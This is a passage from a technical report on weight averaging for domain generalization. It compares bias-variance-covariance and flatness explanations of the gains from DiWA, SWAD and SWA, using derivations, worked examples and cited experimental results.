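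$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}(\theta_{\rm WA})=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

Here $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected value of $\Delta^2$. The last term, the locality term, is the error from treating a weight average as a prediction ensemble. The gain over a single member is again $(M-1)/M$ times the difference between the variance and the covariance, but only up to the locality term, so a gain is no longer guaranteed.

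Members that lie far apart in weight space tend to make more varied predictions, which lowers the covariance, but their distance also makes the approximation less accurate. DiWA's shared starting point and moderate hyperparameter ranges balance these two effects.

### A worked example

Suppose the squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.10, so a single model has an expected error of 0.15. The table gives the error of the average for two values of the covariance, leaving out the locality term.

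| Members $M$ | Covariance 0.08 | Covariance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| 6 | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.131 | 0.093 |
| 60 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| no limit | 0.130 | 0.090 |

For $M=20$ and a covariance of 0.08, the sum is $0.05+0.005+0.076=0.131$. Halving the covariance to 0.04 gives $0.05+0.005+0.038=0.093$, which triples the gain from 0.019 to 0.057. Adding members cannot match this, because the error approaches the squared bias plus the covariance as $M$ grows, and two members already achieve half of the possible gain. Ramé and colleagues write in places that combining $M$ models divides the variance by $M$. This is true of the term $\text{var}/M$, but the variance of the average cannot fall below the covariance, however many members there are.

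This casts some doubt on the DiWA paper's explanation for why averaging 60 linear-probed runs scored 0.4 points more than averaging 20. Ramé and colleagues name the larger number of members as the main reason, but the factor $(M-1)/M$ only rises from 0.950 to 0.983. If accuracy changed in proportion to squared error, the 2.0-point gain of the 20-run average over ERM would grow by about 0.07 points, not 0.4. A more likely cause is lower covariance from the different data splits behind the 60 runs, which Ramé and colleagues list as a further reason. The difference may also be noise.

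In the same example, the variance account predicts a larger gain on unseen domains only if the shift widens the gap between variance and covariance, which means that the members' deviations differ more from one another in absolute terms. This happens if variance and covariance both double. If the shift instead adds 0.05 to each, the error of a single model rises to 0.20 but the gain from averaging stays at 0.019.

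### Which randomness counts as variance

All runs in a DomainBed experiment start from the same ImageNet network and draw on the same source images. A deviation they share as a result counts as bias if the expectation holds the network and images fixed, and as covariance if it averages over them.

Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) showed in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that estimates made with a single training set understate variance and overstate bias by the same amount. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by splitting the data into 50 training sets of 1,000 images, and separately into 20 sets of 2,500, and computing the true values for each size. Estimates from one set were off in the expected direction, and resampling that set with replacement reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

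In the example with a covariance of 0.08, suppose the whole covariance comes from the shared training set and starting point. If the expectation runs over other possible training sets and starting points, the squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.10. If the training set and starting point are held fixed, separate runs are independent, so their covariance is zero. The shared deviation then counts as bias, which raises the squared bias to 0.13 and lowers the variance to 0.02. The networks are the same in both cases, as are the error with 20 members (0.131) and the gain from averaging, but variance is the larger term in the first case and squared bias is larger in the second.

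The claim that variance dominates under covariate shift uses a different definition of variance than the four-term formula does. The formula treats the training set as random, whereas the result that Ramé and colleagues use to link variance to covariate shift holds the training set and the initialization fixed. Anyone reporting a variance on a target domain therefore has to state which one they mean. The difference between variance and covariance is the same under both definitions, so it avoids this ambiguity.

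### Members from a single run

The assumption that members are identically distributed holds for DiWA, whose runs draw their hyperparameters independently from the same ranges. It does not hold for SWAD or MA, whose members are successive checkpoints, because later checkpoints have had more training. Ramé and colleagues satisfy the assumption by numbering the checkpoints in random order, which gives every member the same distribution. This doesn't change the weight average, since it does not depend on the order.

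Shuffling the members is a valid repair, but it changes what the terms mean. Suppose an early checkpoint always predicts 0.3 too high and a late one always 0.1 too low. In their original order, neither error varies. The squared errors of the two checkpoints average 0.05, but averaging their predictions gives an error of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.01. The improvement of 0.04 comes from systematic errors that partly cancel. After shuffling, each member is off by $+0.3$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability, so the squared bias is 0.01, the variance 0.04 and the covariance $-0.04$. The formula still gives a squared error of 0.01 for the average, but the improvement now appears as a reduction in variance.

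Wood and colleagues put such differences in a term separate from variance, the disparity between members' mean predictions. Under this decomposition, averaging different kinds of model does reduce bias. Ramé and colleagues' claim that averaging leaves the bias unchanged therefore partly reflects their definitions, which also count the systematic effect of a high or low learning rate as variance.

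Shuffling also changes the comparison, because the formula then gives the gain over a checkpoint drawn at random from those in the average. MA starts averaging so early that some of these checkpoints are poorly trained and easy to beat. The benchmark instead compares MA with the checkpoint that ERM selects on validation data, and the formula does not determine that gap.

### The size of the locality term

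The notation $O(\bar\Delta^2)$ limits how fast the locality term can grow with distance, but does not specify its sign or the constant. The term's second-order form involves the curvature of the network's output and of the loss, which is one way flatness can enter the formula. In practice, Ramé and colleagues require only that a straight line of low loss connects the members, not that the distances are small. They then check whether the weight average and the prediction ensemble perform alike.

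On the art images of OfficeHome, with 20 members, the two differed as follows.

| Members | Weight average | Prediction ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared initial classifier, moderate hyperparameters | 67.3 | 66.1 | +1.2 |
| Different initial classifiers | 65.0 | 67.5 | −2.5 |
| Extreme hyperparameters | 56.6 | 64.3 | −7.7 |

The theory allows for the large losses in the lower rows, where the approximation fails. The top row matters more, because it is DiWA's normal setting. ERM reached 62.9% on this domain, so the ensemble gained 3.2 points and the weight average 4.4. The bias, variance and covariance of DiWA's members therefore leave more than a quarter of its gain here unexplained. Ramé and colleagues call the difference non-trivial and leave its analysis to future work.

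Arpit and colleagues calculated the second-order difference directly for checkpoints of a single run. They plotted it next to the output, for one output of the network on test-domain images. The difference clustered near zero while the outputs spread over a much wider range, which they took as a sign that MA behaves like an ensemble. But the checkpoints' outputs may also lie close together. It would be better to compare the difference with the distance between the ensemble's output and a single checkpoint's, because that is what averaging adds.

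### The earlier argument from ensembles

Arpit and colleagues had already used a bias-variance argument to explain the gains from averaging. They offered it as an alternative to SWAD's theory because flatness applies to an averaged network but does not readily explain why prediction ensembles help. Their objection has some merit. A prediction ensemble doesn't change its members' weights, so no member becomes flatter, yet the ensemble of six ordinary networks beat ERM by 2.8 points. An account based only on the flatness of the final weights needs a separate explanation for that gain.

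Their decomposition is for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It reads

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)]=\mathrm{CE}(y,\bar f)+\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f,f)],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The left side is the expected loss of a single network. Arpit and colleagues read the mean predictor $\bar f$ as an ensemble. The KL term is positive whenever networks differ, so the ensemble has a lower expected loss than its members.

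Whether the equation is correct depends on the kind of mean. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class, so their average cross-entropy is 0.399. Their mean probability is 0.7, and the right side is $0.357+0.118=0.475$, which is too large. Gupta and colleagues show that the central prediction for this loss comes from averaging log-probabilities, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. Here it is 0.75, and the right side is $0.288+0.112$, which matches the left apart from rounding. Averaging logits, the raw scores a network converts into probabilities, gives the same prediction. Arpit and colleagues define $f$ as a vector of logits early in their paper, and their ensembles average logits, so on that reading the equation holds.

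A larger gap is that $\bar f$ averages over infinitely many training sets, whereas a real ensemble has a few members that share most of their data. Arpit and colleagues acknowledge that a small ensemble will not behave like $\bar f$, and suggest that an ensemble of moving averages does better because each moving average represents many networks. But their argument has no covariance term, and checkpoints from one run deviate in similar ways.

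With covariances included, the suggestion can be checked roughly. If accuracy gains are proportional to reductions in squared error and each moving average contains very many checkpoints, the formula implies that an ensemble of six moving averages should gain as much as an ensemble of six ordinary networks, plus one sixth of the gain from a single moving average. That is $2.8+2.5/6$, or about 3.2 points, while the measured gain was 4.0. The prediction may be too low because of the crude assumption about accuracy, noise, the locality term or the better checkpoint selection that MA allows. A benefit from flatness would also be consistent with the gap. The rule does explain why the two gains only partly add up, since both methods remove some of the same variance.

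### What remains for cross-entropy and accuracy

Ramé and colleagues chose squared error for simplicity and say that their results may extend to other losses. For cross-entropy, most of the argument does carry over. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) proves a bias-variance split for every Bregman divergence, a family of losses that each measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent. Squared error and KL divergence both belong to it. From this split, Wood and colleagues derive

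$$\text{expected ensemble loss}=\text{noise}+\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}.$$

For cross-entropy, diversity is the expected KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to a member's, averaged over members. It is never negative, and for identically distributed members it cannot exceed the average variance. The formula requires combining members in a way that fits the loss, which for cross-entropy means averaging their logits.

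Cross-entropy has no exact counterpart to the covariance term, because that term relies on the ensemble being a plain arithmetic mean of the quantities in the loss. According to *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023), squared error was until then the only known case with an exact bias-variance-covariance formula. For cross-entropy, the variance left after subtracting diversity acts as a floor, as covariance does for squared error.

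An ensemble that averages probabilities instead of logits still never has a higher cross-entropy than its members' average, but the gain now depends on which class is correct. For the earlier two networks, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, averaging logits lowers the loss by 0.112 whichever class is correct. Averaging probabilities lowers it by 0.043 if the class with those probabilities is correct and by 0.294 if the other class is. Gupta and colleagues show that probability averaging can raise or lower the bias, and in their experiments it lowered it. They suggest that this may be partly why classifier ensembles work well, in which case variance reduction would not fully explain even ordinary ensembles.

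DomainBed scores accuracy, and the decomposition fails for accuracy. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a decomposition clean if the variance does not depend on the labels, the bias depends only on a central label and a central prediction, and the terms add up to the expected loss. He proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences and versions of them under a change of variables have a clean decomposition. The 0-1 loss, which counts an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, therefore has none. Wood and colleagues had already reached a similar result for ensembles. Under 0-1 loss, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the labels, however the members' predictions are combined.

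Disagreement among members can therefore lower accuracy. Suppose five members vote on a two-class image. If each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 0.68. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.32. Averaging reinforces the prediction most members make, so it raises accuracy on images they usually get right and lowers it on images they usually get wrong.

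| Loss | What the ensemble averages | Can it be worse than the average member? | Does the gain depend on the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | predictions | no | no |
| Cross-entropy | logits | no | no |
| Cross-entropy | probabilities | no | yes |
| 0-1 error | any rule, such as a majority vote | yes | yes |

Weight averaging adds a locality term in every row. Squared error also applies to classifiers if their predictions are vectors of class probabilities, and it is then called the Brier score. The four-term formula therefore holds for the networks on DomainBed, but only for the Brier score, which DomainBed does not report.

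The two kinds of loss still often move together. In Wood and colleagues' experiments with small networks on handwritten digits, cross-entropy diversity tracked the reduction in 0-1 error almost perfectly as the ensemble grew, with squared correlations of 0.998 for the smaller networks and 0.992 for the larger ones. Adding members left bias and variance constant, so only diversity could change. When they instead fixed the ensemble at ten decision trees and varied the trees' depth, the squared correlation fell to about 0.59. The smaller networks were more diverse than the larger ones but less accurate, because each was weaker. These tests involved no change of domain.

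### An identity that holds on any data

The four-term formula gives the target error itself, while the flatness bound gives only a loose upper limit on it. But the formula's terms are averages over the target domain, and computing the bias requires target labels. Nobody can calculate these terms from source data, so the formula can only explain an error after the fact.

The decomposition also holds, up to the locality term, for any images and labels, so it applies to source domains as well as unseen ones, and to networks trained on random labels. Showing that the terms add up therefore cannot confirm the variance account. The account's empirical claim is that the variance that members do not share makes up a large part of the error on unseen domains, and that this part grows when the inputs shift.

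The gains on familiar domains show why this needs separate evidence. Arpit and colleagues pooled all four domains of a dataset, trained on 80% of the images and tested on a held-out 10%. MA raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on OfficeHome. On unseen domains, it gained 3.1 points on PACS, slightly more than the 2.4 on familiar domains, and 4.0 points on OfficeHome, clearly less than the 6.5. MA removed a larger share of the errors on familiar domains than on unseen ones, 42% against 20% on PACS and 28% against 12% on OfficeHome.

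## Where the two accounts describe the same effect

Near a minimum, a smooth loss is roughly quadratic, shaped like a bowl. When the loss is exactly quadratic, averaging moves the weights down the side of the bowl towards the bottom, and for simple models the resulting drop in loss equals the variance removed. The derivation in the first three subsections is original to this report and uses only standard algebra.

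### One gain, computed in two ways

Let the loss at weights $w$ be

$$L(w)=L_0+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*),$$

where $w^*$ is the minimum and $H$, the Hessian, gives the curvature, which is the same everywhere. Suppose the $M$ members are independent draws with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$, which describes how far they scatter in each direction of weight space. The expected loss of one member is

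$$\mathbb E\,L(w_m)=L_0+\tfrac12(\mu-w^*)^\top H(\mu-w^*)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HS).$$

The middle term is the cost of an error that all members share. The last term is the cost of their scatter, with each direction weighted by its curvature. The mean of $M$ members has the same expected position $\mu$ but a covariance of only $S/M$, so averaging changes the last term alone and lowers the expected loss by

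$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\mathrm{tr}(HS).$$

So far this is pure geometry, with no mention of predictions. Now take a model whose output is linear in its weights, $f(x,w)=\phi(x)^\top w$. A frozen pretrained network with a trainable last layer has this form, and $\phi(x)$ is then the vector of features it computes from image $x$. Under squared error the Hessian is $H=2\,\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]$. The variance of the prediction on image $x$ is $\phi^\top S\phi$, and its mean over all images is

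$$\mathbb E_x[\phi^\top S\phi]=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HS).$$

The drop in loss is therefore $(1-1/M)$ times the mean prediction variance, the same gain that the four-term formula gives for independent members. If the weights of two members have covariance $C$, then $S-C$ replaces $S$ in the trace, and variance minus covariance likewise replaces variance in the four-term formula. The locality term is zero because averaging the weights of linear models gives the same result as averaging their predictions.

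In such a model, reaching a lower point in the bowl is the same thing as cancelling the members' errors, so no experiment could separate the two. They can differ in a fine-tuned ResNet-50, which is not linear in its weights, but only to the extent that the network or its loss departs from this simple case.

### Centring without any change in curvature

A one-dimensional example shows how the same event can register as a gain in flatness. Let the loss be $hw^2/2$, with one member at $+a$ and one at $-a$, so that their average lies at 0. The curvature is $h$ at all three points. SWAD's theorem, however, measures flatness by the worst loss within a radius $\gamma$. For either member, the worst step leads further up the side of the bowl, and the loss rises by

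$$\tfrac h2(a+\gamma)^2-\tfrac h2a^2=ha\gamma+\tfrac h2\gamma^2 .$$

At the average, the rise is only $h\gamma^2/2$. With $h=1$, $a=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the rise is 0.105 at a member and 0.005 at the average. By this measure the average is 21 times as flat as its members, although it lies in the same bowl and has the same curvature.

| Measure of flatness | At a member | At the average |
|---|---|---|
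| Worst rise within $\gamma$ | $ha\gamma+h\gamma^2/2$ | $h\gamma^2/2$ |
| Mean rise over steps of $+\gamma$ and $-\gamma$ | $h\gamma^2/2$ | $h\gamma^2/2$ |
| Curvature | $h$ | $h$ |

In a quadratic loss, centring changes only the worst-case measure of flatness. It leaves the mean rise in loss unchanged, because steps downhill offset steps uphill. A drop in the mean rise or in the Hessian's eigenvalues therefore means that the curvature differs between the two points, which is better evidence for flatness as a separate cause.

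With many weights, the extra term is roughly $\gamma$ times the length of the gradient. If the members scatter independently around the minimum, averaging $M$ of them divides the typical gradient length by $\sqrt M$. Ramé and colleagues leave this term out of their approximation to SWAD's robust loss, and so assume that the weights are at a minimum, but checkpoints from the middle of a run usually are not. Averaging can therefore lower the robust loss in the theorem simply by removing scatter, and such a drop does not favour the flatness account over the variance account.

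### When the target minimum lies elsewhere

On an unseen domain, the loss has a different minimum $w_T$ and a different curvature $H_T$. Suppose the members scatter around the source minimum $w_S$. The expected target loss of their average is then

$$\mathbb E\,L_T(\bar w)=L_{T,0}+\tfrac12(w_S-w_T)^\top H_T(w_S-w_T)+\frac1{2M}\mathrm{tr}(H_TS).$$

Averaging reduces only the last term, which comes from scatter among the members. The middle term, the loss added by the displacement between the source and target minima, stays the same however many members are averaged. Flatness, in the sense of low target curvature, reduces both terms. Flatness and averaging therefore act on different parts of one expansion, since flatness reduces the loss that a given displacement adds and averaging reduces the scatter itself.

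In one dimension, with members at $+1$ and $-1$ and a target loss of $h_T(w-d)^2/2$, the numbers are:

| Displacement $d$ | Target curvature $h_T$ | Mean loss of members | Loss of average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

If the minimum moves by 2, averaging still reduces the loss by 1.0, but that is now a fifth of the loss instead of all of it. This matches Arpit and colleagues' results, where MA removed a larger share of the errors on familiar domains than on unseen ones, though accuracy is not a quadratic loss. Halving the target curvature halves both the total loss and the gain from averaging. Averaging therefore helps less when the loss is flatter, unless the members also scatter more widely.

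In the second row, averaging gives a lower target loss than the mean of the members' losses, but the member at $+1$ does better still, with a loss of 1 compared with 4 for the averaged model. The two members perform equally well on the source domain, so source data could not have identified the better one.

For the linear model under squared error, the gain from averaging depends on the target images, through $H_T$, but not on their labels. A correlation shift that leaves the images unchanged moves $w_T$ but does not affect the gain. Covariate shift can raise or lower the gain by changing $H_T$, and the gain grows if the target images have larger features in the directions in which the members disagree.

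The flatness account assumes that source flatness helps on the target because the two losses are flat in the same directions, which this expansion does not guarantee. The expansion depends on the curvature of the target loss along the displacement, but training and flatness measurements have access only to the curvature of the source loss.

### The centre of a wide basin

Real losses are not exactly quadratic, and the original argument for SWA relies partly on that. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) trained a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from one small batch of images at a time. They mapped training loss and test error on a plane through three points of the training path. SGD's weights lay near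 the edge of a region of good networks, and their average lay near its centre. The test error map resembled the training loss map but was shifted.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that the centre matters because the good region shifts between training and testing. A point at the edge of the good region for training may fall outside the good region for testing, while a point in the middle stays inside. The average often had a slightly higher training loss than SGD's final weights but a lower test error. They stress that the average is a flatter place in the same basin, not a different minimum. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) also describes SWA as moving the weights closer to the centroid of the good region.

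For example, suppose the source loss has a flat-bottomed basin, with zero loss for $w$ between $-1$ and $1$ and a steep rise outside, and the members are at $-1$ and $+1$. Both members and their average at 0 have zero loss on the source, so averaging gains nothing there. If the target basin is shifted 0.5 to the right, it runs from $-0.5$ to $1.5$, which excludes the member at $-1$ but includes the average. Averaging therefore helps only on the target, whereas with a quadratic loss, averaging that helps on the target would also help on the source. Yet the variance account also covers the flat-bottomed case, because only one member has a nonzero loss on the target and the average avoids that error.

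Some of the 2018 evidence suggests a real difference in curvature. Izmailov and colleagues moved away from the averaged weights and from SGD's weights along ten random directions, and both training loss and test error rose more slowly from the average. In a quadratic loss, a more central position alone should not slow the rise on average, because random directions are as likely to start downhill as uphill. Along the line between the two solutions, the loss was also very steep close to SGD's weights, on one side only, and nearly level around the average.

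The same paper also contains a variance argument. Izmailov and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei that, under strong simplifying assumptions, SGD at a constant learning rate draws its weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. In a space of $d$ dimensions, nearly all such draws lie close to the surface of an ellipsoid, at a distance of $\sqrt d$ from the centre once each direction is rescaled by its spread. The average of 20 independent draws lies at about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, of that distance. Independent noise in a high-dimensional space would therefore place the members at the edge and their average near the middle even if the bowl had the same curvature throughout, so the map alone cannot establish that averaging has found a flatter place.

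### The claim that averaging only reduces variance

In *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited*, Guo, Jin and Liu (2022) start from the statistical view that averaging weights reduces variance. In the journal version (2023), they contrast this with the wide-optimum view and note that SWA combines a cyclical or high learning rate with weight averaging. They separate the two in experiments by comparing the averaged network with the checkpoints that go into it, and those checkpoints with the network from which SWA started.

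Using a high learning rate and averaging the weights each raised accuracy substantially when the starting network had trained on CIFAR for only 30 epochs, but did little when it had already converged. The study concludes that the high learning rate lets training explore more of the weight space, while averaging helps because the mean of the last few iterates varies less than the final one, as in classical statistics.

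The quadratic expansion explains much of this pattern. In runs without momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), SWA sometimes stayed in a deep valley where the gradients were close to zero. The checkpoints then barely differed, so $S$ was close to zero and averaging had little to remove. An unconverged run at a high learning rate has a large $S$, so averaging can help it a lot.

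The evidence that averaging *only* reduces variance is weaker. It rests mainly on the observation that the average was always more accurate than the worst of its checkpoints, but a move to the centre of a wide basin would produce the same result. The evidence also concerns the spread of test accuracy between checkpoints, whereas the four-term formula contains the variance of predictions on each image.

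The study reports cases in which SWA lowered accuracy. On MUTAG, a small dataset of graphs, the optimizer Adam reached 89% after 300 epochs, but switching to SWA for the last 30 epochs gave 84%. On a text task, fine-tuning with SGD gave 87.98% and SWA gave 87.50%. The study takes the lower accuracy as a sign that SWA found no wider optimum there. That inference assumes that wider optima have higher accuracy, which is the point in dispute.

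### Curvature against confidence

If the variance account is right, a weight average should behave much like a prediction ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues argued this before DiWA, using the same second-order expansion. They added that single members differ from one another by a larger, first-order amount, and they measured both differences on CIFAR-100. The class probabilities of consecutive checkpoints differed by 0.126 on average, and those of the weight average and the ensemble by 0.079, which is a larger difference than "second-order" suggests. If all pairs of checkpoints differed by about 0.126, a single checkpoint would lie roughly 0.08 to 0.09 from the ensemble, so the weight average would be hardly closer to the ensemble than a single checkpoint is. Checkpoints further apart in the run probably differ by more, which would put single checkpoints further from the ensemble. The predicted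 labels matched better, with the weight average and the ensemble choosing the same class for 95.3% of images, against at most 87.3% for consecutive checkpoints.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, estimated the resulting difference in loss. They take two members with weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ and the weighted average $\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$, and compare it with an ensemble that mixes the members' logits in the same proportions. For cross-entropy they obtain

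$$L^{\rm soup}_\alpha-L^{\rm ens}_\alpha\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}2\left(-\frac{d^2}{d\alpha^2}L^{\rm soup}_\alpha+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\mathrm{Var}_{Y\sim p}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

Here $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two members' logits for class $Y$, and the variance is over classes drawn from the averaged network's predicted probabilities $p$. The factor $\beta$ rescales the logits so that the averaged network's confidence matches its accuracy.

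The derivation starts from the difference in logits between the ensemble and the weight average, which is approximately $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$ times the second derivative of the logits along the line between the members. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits converts this into a difference in loss. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss along the line is the sum of a term that contains the second derivative of the logits and a term that equals the variance in the formula. Solving for the first term gives the result.

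The curvature term favours the weight average, and the variance term favours the ensemble. The variance term is small if the members are similar, or if the averaged network is confident, because $p$ then puts nearly all its probability on one class. High curvature between the members makes the weight average better than the ensemble, so flatness between them does not explain any advantage the weight average has over the ensemble.

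The formula also shows that the two accounts overlap for cross-entropy. If the logits are linear in the weights, the weight average and the ensemble are the same predictor, so the left side is zero. The two terms on the right must then cancel, which means that, as with squared error, the curvature of the loss between the members equals their disagreement. The two quantities differ only to the extent that the logits depend nonlinearly on the weights.

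Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of fine-tuned CLIP networks, with eleven values of $\alpha$ and six test sets. With the highest learning rate excluded, the approximation correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and usually had the right sign. They did not expect it to be tight at the highest rate, where the networks lie far from their starting point.

In the main experiment, with 72 fine-tuned networks, the ensemble was more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos (81.2% against 80.0% for the uniform weight average), but the weight average was more accurate over five shifted test sets (51.5% against 50.8%). The formula does not obviously predict this reversal. Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images, which raises the variance term and should favour the ensemble. If the approximation holds and loss tracks error, the curvature term must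 grow more than the variance term under shift. The plots that test the formula show only the sum of the two terms, so they do not show whether this happens.

### Averaging as learning-rate decay

Averaging weights along a single run also resembles the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (2023) shows that several popular averaging methods each have an equivalent learning-rate schedule. It compares the averaged weights with those from short runs that branch off the main run and follow a suitable schedule.

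The one-dimensional bowl shows why (the calculation is again this text's own). Let each SGD step use the gradient $hw$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with learning rate $\eta$. After many steps the weight scatters around the minimum with a variance of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2h)$, so a lower learning rate shrinks the scatter directly. The mean of $T$ successive weights has a variance of about $\sigma^2/(h^2T)$ once $T$ is large. The two are equal if

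$$\eta=\frac{2}{hT}.$$

With $h=1$, averaging the weights over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the scatter as much as lowering the learning rate to 0.002. Successive weights are strongly correlated, so averaging 1,000 of them reduces the scatter only as much as averaging about 53 independent ones would. The weights drift more slowly in directions of low curvature, so the same window removes much less of the scatter there.

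In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) found that averaged checkpoints of a long run performed about as well on validation data as a run whose learning rate fell faster. They used seven large training tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. In a speech-recognition test, averaging improved the final result substantially if the learning rate stayed constant or fell only a little, and hardly at all if the rate fell to zero. However, replacing learning-rate decay with averaging gave worse results on every task except a medical-imaging one with very noisy scores, and combining the two worked best.

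Izmailov and colleagues' results support both accounts. They trained one network at a constant learning rate of 0.05 and averaged its weights from epoch 140 to epoch 300. The individual checkpoints were about 65% accurate, and the average was 81.7% accurate. Ordinary training of the same architecture with a decaying rate gave 80.8%, so decay achieved most of the gain without averaging. But stochastic weight averaging (SWA) also beat decayed training at an equal number of epochs, with 79.8% against 78.5% for the 164-layer ResNet. In a quadratic bowl, a decayed run would end at the centre, so averaging would add nothing. In a flat-bottomed basin, the run would stop just inside the edge, where the gradient disappears, and only averaging would move the weights to the middle.

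None of these tasks involves an unseen domain, but they suggest a control for tasks that do. If an ERM baseline trains at a constant learning rate, some of the gain from MA or SWAD may come from removing scatter that learning rate decay would also remove. A fair test would decay the baseline's learning rate and credit only the remaining gain to averaging.

Learning-rate decay cannot replace averaging over separate runs in the same way, because it removes the scatter within a run but each run can still settle in a different place. Wortsman and colleagues found that combining runs still helped when each had already averaged its own checkpoints. Combining runs also helped the MA networks on DomainBed.

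### Where the predictions differ

Experiments can separate the two accounts only if flatness means something other than centring. Suppose the flatness account attributes the gain to low curvature at the final weights, and the variance account attributes it to averaging out disagreement between the models. Their predictions then differ in five comparisons, most of which Ramé and colleagues use to argue against the flatness account.

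| Comparison | If low curvature causes the gain | If cancelled disagreement causes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SAM alone | Should do about as well as averaging, since it targets flatness directly | Should not match averaging, since a single network has no members to average |
| SAM plus averaging | Should add to the gain if it makes the weights flatter still | Adds to the gain only if SAM improves the members or makes them differ more |
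| More diverse members | No extra gain if the average is equally flat | A larger gain, until the locality term outweighs it |
| Prediction ensembles | No gain, since no member's weights change | A gain close to that of weight averaging |
| Type of shift | Helps whether the inputs or their relation to labels change | Helps mainly under covariate shift, since averaging leaves the displacement from correlation shift in place |

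## Does measured flatness track accuracy on unseen domains?

Flatness can explain the gains from averaging only if averaged networks are flatter than ordinary ones and flatter networks do better on unseen domains. Cha and colleagues found both on PACS for a handful of training methods, but studies that compare dozens or hundreds of networks have mostly not found that flatter networks do better on unseen domains.

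### SWAD's measurements on PACS

Cha and colleagues measured flatness as the mean rise in loss when the weights move a distance $\gamma$ in a random direction:

$$\mathcal F_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=\gamma}\big[\mathcal E(\theta+\Delta)-\mathcal E(\theta)\big].$$

They estimated each value from 100 random directions. They chose the mean rather than the worst case because a finite sample estimates the mean without bias. Their text describes a sphere around $\theta$, as above, but their printed formula averages over weight vectors of length $\|\theta\|+\gamma$, which form a sphere around the origin.

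They plotted this rise over a range of radii for ERM, SAM, SWAD and two versions of SWA, with cyclical and constant learning rates. They used each PACS domain in turn as the target and computed the rise on both the source domains and the unseen one. SAM and SWA were flatter than ERM on average, SWA was flatter than SAM, and SWAD was the flattest in every plot.

Accuracy on the unseen domains followed the same order, with 85.3% for ERM, 85.5% for SAM, 85.9% for cyclical SWA and 87.1% for SWAD. This is an association across four methods on one dataset. A random ordering of four methods would match the flatness ranking one time in 24, and the gap between ERM and SAM is smaller than ERM's standard error of 0.4 points. SWAD also leaves overfitted weights out of its average, which could raise accuracy regardless of the effect on flatness.

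Still, in a quadratic bowl, being closer to the centre would not by itself lower the mean rise in loss, so SWAD's lower curves suggest that the shape of the loss differs.

In the same accuracy experiment, CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, raised accuracy on source domains by 1.0 point but lowered it on unseen domains by 1.5 points. Cha and colleagues attribute such failures to ignoring flatness, but they plotted no flatness curves for CutMix. Those curves would provide a harder test of their explanation, which would fail if CutMix networks were as flat as SWA's.

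### The loss surfaces

Cha and colleagues also mapped the loss on a plane through three checkpoints of an ERM run, from iterations 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500. For every target domain, the checkpoints lay near the edge of a flat region of the source loss, and their mean lay near its centre. The mean also lay near the centre of the low-loss region on the target domain.

The mean in these maps is the average of the three checkpoints, not SWAD's own solution, so it always lies in the middle of their triangle. As with Izmailov and colleagues' maps, noise alone could have put the checkpoints at the edge. An epoch on PACS takes 83 iterations, so all three checkpoints come from epoch 30 or later, whereas ERM reached its best validation accuracy in fewer than six epochs.

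The target maps do show that, on PACS and in the planes Cha and colleagues chose, the source and target losses are low in roughly the same place. This supports one assumption of the flatness account.

### Worst case, mean and trace

The bound in the SWAD paper depends on the worst rise in loss, the plots show the mean rise, and Ramé and colleagues used the trace of the Hessian in the DiWA paper. Near a minimum and for small $\gamma$, a network with $d$ weights has

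$$\text{worst rise}\approx\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H),\qquad \text{mean rise}\approx\frac{\gamma^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

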